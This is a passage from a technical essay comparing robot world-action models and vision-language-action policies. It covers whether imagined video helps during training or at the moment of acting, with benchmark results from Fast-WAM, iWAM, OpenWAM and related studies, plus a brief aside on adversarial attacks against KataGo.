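| Unusual positions in training, version of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The two training defences worked against the attacks they were trained on, but did not fix the general weakness. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers. Most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the same weakness, and human players can easily handle the differences.

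*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that more search helped the December 2023 version of KataGo against one of the new attackers. The attacker's win rate fell from 65% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move to 27% when it searched 65,536. This 16-fold increase in search reduced the win rate much more than a 2,400-fold increase did for the original KataGo. The comparison is rough because the attackers differed, but it fits the idea that search becomes more useful once training has partly corrected KataGo's judgement.

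A robot should reach such states far less often than KataGo did in these games, because it has no opponent looking for its weaknesses. But a planner's own search can have a similar effect to a hostile opponent, because it tries hundreds of actions and selects those that its model or score rates too highly.

### Shifting the two datasets separately

Most of these experiments can't settle the objection because the data for the policy and the world model either changed together or stayed fixed. A better test would vary them independently. For the car, researchers could train two policies and two world models, one of each with recordings made beside the kerb and one without. They would replace the missing kerb recordings with an equal amount of ordinary driving, so that the datasets differed only in coverage. Then they would start the car beside the kerb with every combination of policy and world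 model, with and without the planner.

| Policy has kerb data | Model has kerb data | If the objection is right | If local physics carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Planner helps | Planner helps |
| No | No | Planner fails or does harm | Planner still helps |
| Yes | No | Planner does harm | Planner makes little difference |
| Yes | Yes | Planner has little to add | Planner has little to add |

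The second row is the decisive case, but *Back on Track* mainly tested the first, because its world model, unlike its policy, had trained on the same kinds of disturbance used in the test.

Jia and colleagues came closest to varying the model alone. They kept the Push-T tasks and recordings the same and progressively reduced the model's numerical precision. A planner that started its search from recorded sequences solved 86 of 96 new episodes with the intact DINO-WM, 57 at 6 bits, 44 at 5 bits and 6 at 4 bits. Averaging the recordings without a model solved 53. The value of planning therefore depended on the model's quality. But lower precision can damage predictions everywhere, including in familiar states, while the objection concerns a model that is accurate in familiar states and inaccurate off-route.

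The researchers would also have to score every combination the same way, for example by the distance from the predicted position to the middle of the lane. Otherwise a badly trained value function could look like a fault in the world model. Repeating the tests with 30, 300 and 3,000 candidates would help identify the cause of failures. If success rose with more candidates, the planner had not been searching enough, and if it fell, the planner was exploiting the model's errors.

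## Does a world model help during training or at the moment of acting?

A WAM takes time to imagine even one future, and it is unclear whether the robot needs that step at all.

Learning to predict video may improve what the policy learns during training. To predict the next second of a scene, a network has to represent where a robot's gripper is, what it touches and how a pushed cup moves, and the action network can use the same features. If so, developers could switch off video prediction after training. Alternatively, predicting the future while acting may improve each decision. If a self-driving car's model generates a video of the car returning to the middle of the lane, the action network only has to work out which steering would produce that video.

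A WAM that imagines first splits its task into two factors:

p(A | o, ℓ) = sum over possible futures O of p(O | o, ℓ) × p(A | o, ℓ, O)

A policy without imagination learns the left-hand side directly. The imagined future adds no new facts about the scene, because the network computes it from the same observation o and instruction ℓ. It can still help if the video model handles unfamiliar scenes better than a direct policy does. This is plausible because the video model has learned from a great deal of web video, while the direct policy learns its actions only from robot recordings.

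If the benefit comes from training, a fast reactive policy can have it without any delay.

Two papers examined a similar question in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to search for good moves. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick et al., 2021) found that planning helped most during learning, by improving the policy's training targets and the data the agent collected. Planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand et al., 2021) found that planning, an extra prediction task and varied training data all helped MuZero on unseen game levels, but the benefits were less consistent on new robot-arm tasks. These are useful precedents, but MuZero compares many possible moves, which most WAMs do not.

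### Removing the imagined video

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, trained four versions of one policy to separate the two benefits. (Fast-WAM is a different system from the similarly named Faster-WAM.) Each version joins a pretrained video model with 5 billion parameters to an action network with 1 billion. Training minimises

L = L_action + λ × L_video

where the two terms measure errors in the predicted actions and the predicted video, and λ sets the weight of the second.

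In Fast-WAM, the action network can use the video network's features of the current image but not of future images, so it can't learn to depend on future ones. At run time, the video network processes the current image once and generates nothing. Two other versions generate future video at run time, either together with the actions or before them. The fourth version works like Fast-WAM but trains without L_video.

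| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Video training, no imagination at run time | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video training, imagines video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video training, imagines video first | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training, no imagination | 83.8% | 93.5% |

On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with about 50 two-arm tasks, dropping video training lowered the success rate by 8.0 percentage points, while dropping imagination did not lower it. On a physical robot that folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. The version that imagined video first had the highest success rate of the four, but it took 810 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM. π0.5, a VLA with extensive robot pretraining, folded towels better and faster than any of the four versions.

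Although the averages were similar, imagining video first made a large difference on individual tasks, helping on some and hurting on others. When the task was to press a stapler, Fast-WAM succeeded in 93.5% of trials, while the version that imagined video first succeeded in 53.5%. When the task was to move a stapler onto a pad, Fast-WAM succeeded in 70.5% and the other version in 87.0%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, found further support for the training explanation on the same benchmark. Their policy generates video and actions together through a series of small refinements. If predicting the future before acting were important, refining the video ahead of the actions should help, because the actions could then be based on a clearer picture of the future. They tried several such schedules, and none did better than refining both at the same pace. However, blocking the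 action network's connection to the video network reduced success from 92.4% to 87.4%.

All these RoboTwin results come from scenes similar to those in the training data, which contained 2,500 demonstrations from tidy scenes and 25,000 from scenes with randomised clutter, lighting and textures. Fast-WAM scored almost exactly the same in tidy and randomised scenes. The experiment shows that a policy can do without imagination in conditions it has trained for, but it doesn't cover the unfamiliar conditions in which an agent needs to recover.

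### The same comparison in unfamiliar places

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) compared a policy that uses imagination with one that does not, in environments neither had seen. The first generates video and then chooses actions to match it, while the second follows the Fast-WAM design. Both started from the same pretrained video model that Yuan and colleagues used, and both were trained on DROID, whose demonstrations come from 564 scenes.

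| Task | With imagination | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cube into bowl (simulated) | 97.5% | 0% |
| Can into mug (simulated) | 92.5% | 0% |
| Banana into bin (simulated) | 100% | 27.5% |
| Three blocks into bowl (real) | 85% | 0% |
| Pen from cup to table (real) | 85% | 30% |
| Fold towel (real) | 70% | 10% |

The averages were 96.7% and 9.2% in simulation, and 80.0% and 13.3% on the physical robot. With 40 trials per simulated task and 20 per real one, chance cannot explain gaps this large. The policy without imagination put at least one block in the bowl in 80% of trials but never placed all three.

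The gap was much smaller on LIBERO-PRO, which alters familiar simulated tasks. Across four kinds of change, the imagining policy succeeded in an average of 51.6% of trials and the other policy in 44.5%. When Kapoor and colleagues trained the video model first and then froze it, the success rates were 54.4% and 51.3%. On the unaltered tasks, the two policies differed by about one percentage point, which agrees with the Fast-WAM experiments.

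In one group of tasks, imagination made almost no difference when the researchers changed only the colour or appearance of objects. When they also made a bowl 1.5 times larger, the policy with imagination succeeded in 60.8% of trials and the one without it in 44.4%. The generated videos showed the gripper meeting the larger bowl correctly, which suggests that imagination helped by giving the action network a correct motion to follow.

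Imagination helped little when objects started in new places. With joint training, success rates were 2.7% with imagination and 0.9% without it. The video model had overfitted to the object positions in its training data. If a generated video shows the gripper reaching for the bowl's old position, an action network that follows the video accurately will miss. Freezing the video model made its predictions more accurate, but success rates rose only to 10.9% with imagination and 10.5% without it.

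### A substitute that takes one pass

The imagining policy runs its large video network nine times for each action chunk. iWAM is designed to get the same benefit from a single pass.

The video model starts with random noise, z₁, and turns it into a video, z₀, by many small steps. Each sample of noise leads to one particular future. A shortcut would be to take only the first step and give the network's internal features to the action network. This doesn't work with an ordinary model, because its best estimate after one step is

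z₁ − v(z₁) = average of all futures that could follow the current scene

where v is the direction of change that the network predicts. The noise cancels out, so every sample gives the same blurred average. If half the demonstrations show a car passing a fallen tree on the left and half on the right, the average shows it doing both, which doesn't tell the action network where to steer.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore train the video network to make the whole journey in one jump, in either direction. They then train the action network in three steps:

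1. Take the real video that followed a moment in a demonstration and run the network backwards to find the noise that corresponds to it.
2. Run the network forwards once from that noise and keep its internal features.
3. Train the action network to produce the demonstrated actions from those features.

At run time the system draws random noise, runs the video network once, and gives the resulting features to the action network without ever generating a complete video.

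The backward step keeps the imagined future consistent with the demonstrated actions. If training used random noise instead, the features might represent passing on the left while the recorded steering goes right. A version trained with random noise succeeded in less than 3% of simulated trials on DROID. It did as well as the full method on LIBERO-PRO, probably because LIBERO demonstrations of a task are so similar that a random future is usually close to the recorded one.

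The full method succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated DROID trials. A variant that takes fewer steps to produce actions succeeded in 91.7% of trials in simulation and 85.0% on the physical robot, and it was about six times faster than the policy that generates complete videos. The robot therefore seems to need to commit to a particular future, but not to predict it in detail.

### How far to trust the gap

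Kapoor and colleagues trained the Fast-WAM baseline themselves. They followed the published procedure but doubled the training from the usual 100,000 steps to 200,000, which helped slightly, so there is no sign that they neglected it. But a method's inventors have more reason to perfect their own system than a competing one, and no independent group in these comparisons has confirmed the gap of almost 90 points.

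There is also a difference in how the policies used the instruction. The imagining policy and iWAM both used prompt guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the instruction on the video model's prediction:

guided prediction = 7 × prediction with the instruction − 6 × prediction without it

The Fast-WAM baseline had no guidance setting. It sometimes moved objects that the instruction did not mention, an error that guidance should reduce. Some of the gap may therefore come from guidance rather than from predicting the future.

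π0.5 provides another reason for caution. It generates no video, yet it succeeded in 65.0% of the simulated trials. This is well below 96.7%, but it shows that a policy without imagination can do far better than 9.2% in these scenes. π0.5 had much broader robot pretraining, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of imagination either.

A separate comparison suggests that Fast-WAM copes badly with unfamiliar conditions. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 49.1% on LIBERO-Plus, down from 97.6% on the standard tasks. The paper's own plain VLA scored 71.8% on LIBERO-Plus.

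The two sets of experiments are compatible if video training is enough in familiar scenes and a specific imagined future helps in new ones. An independent group could test this by training Yuan and colleagues' four versions on DROID, with the same guidance wherever the design allows.

### Comparing WAMs with VLAs

If video pretraining teaches a policy how the world moves, WAMs should tolerate changes better than VLAs. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven kinds of change on two benchmarks. These are some of the results on its altered version of RoboTwin. MOTUS is a hybrid of a video model and a vision-language model.

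| Condition | π0.5 (VLA) | X-VLA (VLA) | MOTUS (hybrid) | LingBot-VA (WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 78.4% | 65.6% | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| Changed light | 49.6% | 63.1% | 84.6% | 89.0% |
| Image noise | 64.9% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 80.9% |
| Changed camera | 45.6% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 28.9% |
| Changed arm position | 27.6% | 65.2% | 85.0% | 36.2% |
| All seven changes | 58.6% | 53.1% | 71.5% | 74.2% |

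LingBot-VA has the best overall score, but it was already the best policy on the unaltered tasks. Its lead over π0.5 was 13.7 points before the changes and 15.6 points after them. Most of its advantage therefore comes from being better at these tasks in general, and only a little comes from tolerating change better.

The order reversed on LIBERO-Plus, where π0.5 scored 85.7%, ahead of two WAMs, Cosmos-Policy (82.2%) and GE-Act (80.3%). Neither benchmark supports a general ranking of the two families.

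The kind of change explains some of the conflict. On both benchmarks, the WAMs handled odd lighting and noisy images well. Cosmos-Policy's video model even removed the noise from the robot arm in its predicted images. LingBot-VA did badly when the position of the camera or arm changed, which alters the scene's geometry rather than its appearance. Cosmos-Policy also had its lowest score, 63.3%, when the arm position changed.

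The models' training data also differ. Cosmos-Policy's only robot data were demonstrations of the test tasks, so its 82.2% is good evidence that video pretraining is valuable. LingBot-VA trained on about 16,000 hours of robot data from many machines, and π0.5 trained on data from several kinds of robot, web images and high-level planning tasks. Comparing the models' scores therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences.

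A policy's score can depend even on the software used to run it. When Zhang and colleagues reran π0 on LIBERO-Plus with the developers' official code and released model, its overall score rose from the published 53.6% to 69.4%, and its score with a changed arm position rose from 6.0% to 40.8%. A ten-point difference between policies from different papers may therefore mean very little.

The WAMs were also slower than π0.5, which took 63 milliseconds to produce an action chunk. The fastest WAM took 300 milliseconds, and LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds with the settings used on RoboTwin. Its developers use fewer refinement steps on real robots, which cuts the time to 480 milliseconds, but the robustness scores don't measure how well it tolerates changes at that speed.

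### Adding prediction to an existing VLA

Ma and colleagues avoided many of these problems by adding world modelling to the same VLA in four different ways. The additions predict compressed features of four future images, up to 16 steps ahead, rather than generating video. The first is used only during training, to make the VLA's visual features predictive of the future ones. The other three leave part of the addition in place at run time.

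| Addition | Part kept at run time | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, new scenes | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.8% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| Training exercise | None | 74.1% | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Inputs that summarise the future | The extra inputs | 72.9% | 12.6% | 13.5% |
| Predictor linked to the action network at every layer | Predictor | 76.2% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| Separate predictor | Predictor | 74.7% | 11.8% | 15.1% |

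On LIBERO-Plus, the training exercise alone achieved about half of the best gain. In new RoboTwin scenes, it did better than any version that kept a predictor. Keeping a predictor helped more with moving objects, which makes sense because the robot has to reach for where an object will be, but success was still rare in that test. Over four tasks on a physical robot, two with moving objects, average success rose from 45.0% to between 56.3% and 73.8%, and the linked predictor did best.

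Some of the differences between rows are small enough to be chance. Ma and colleagues repeated the LIBERO-Plus comparison with three training runs for each model. The plain VLA averaged 71.4% and the linked predictor 76.4%, with little variation between runs, so that gain is reliable. A predictor also makes the network larger, but in a control experiment, learning to predict the future helped more than the extra capacity did. The predictor adds little time, raising each decision from 103 to 136 milliseconds.

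The same additions had different effects on π0.5. In new RoboTwin scenes, the training exercise lowered its success rate from 46.4% to 41.0%, while the linked predictor raised it to 49.7%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the exercise distorted visual features that π0.5 had already learned for controlling robots. The predictor is separate, so it leaves those features mostly unchanged. Whether a world model is better used during training or at the moment of acting may therefore depend on whether the policy has already had good robot training.

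Pretraining mattered much more than any of these additions. In the new RoboTwin scenes, π0.5 without a world model beat the other plain VLA by 33.7 points, while the best addition improved that VLA by 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues also found that pretraining on robot data and first-person human video helped mainly in scenes unlike those used for later training. Robot data alone gave the best results in familiar scenes, but adding human video improved results in unfamiliar ones.

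The choice of training scenes had a similarly large effect. Ma and colleagues' plain VLA trained only in tidy RoboTwin scenes, and its success rate fell from 52.3% in those scenes to 12.7% in randomised ones. Fast-WAM, which trained in both kinds of scene, showed no such drop.

### New scenes are different from recoveries

Almost all these tests measure how well a policy handles new scenes and tasks. None starts a policy in the middle of a failure or counts how often it recovers from its own mistakes.

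World modelling helped little even when arm positions changed, the condition closest to an off-route state. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the plain VLA succeeded in 51.4% of such trials, and the versions with each of the four additions succeeded in 46.8% to 53.5%. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA succeeded less than half as often with changed arm positions. Success rates hardly fell for two policies, MOTUS, which has a video model, and X-VLA, which doesn't.

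Kapoor and colleagues observed that when their Fast-WAM baseline missed a grasp, it sometimes abandoned the object and moved to an unrelated one instead of trying again. They don't report how often the imagining policy retried after a miss, so its higher success rate may mean that it recovered more often or that it missed less.

Imagination may work less well after a failure. The DROID data used in these experiments excluded unsuccessful episodes, so the video model was trained on few robot failures. If a cup falls from the gripper, the model may draw on web video and show the gripper going back for it, which would be a useful guide. It may also show the gripper continuing as though it still held the cup.

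Researchers could test this by starting policies with and without imagination from the same failed states, as FRBench and FSR-Bench do for other policies. They could also include a planner that imagines several futures and acts on the best one. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that iWAM could score each possible future in a single pass, which would make such a planner much faster, but they have not built one.
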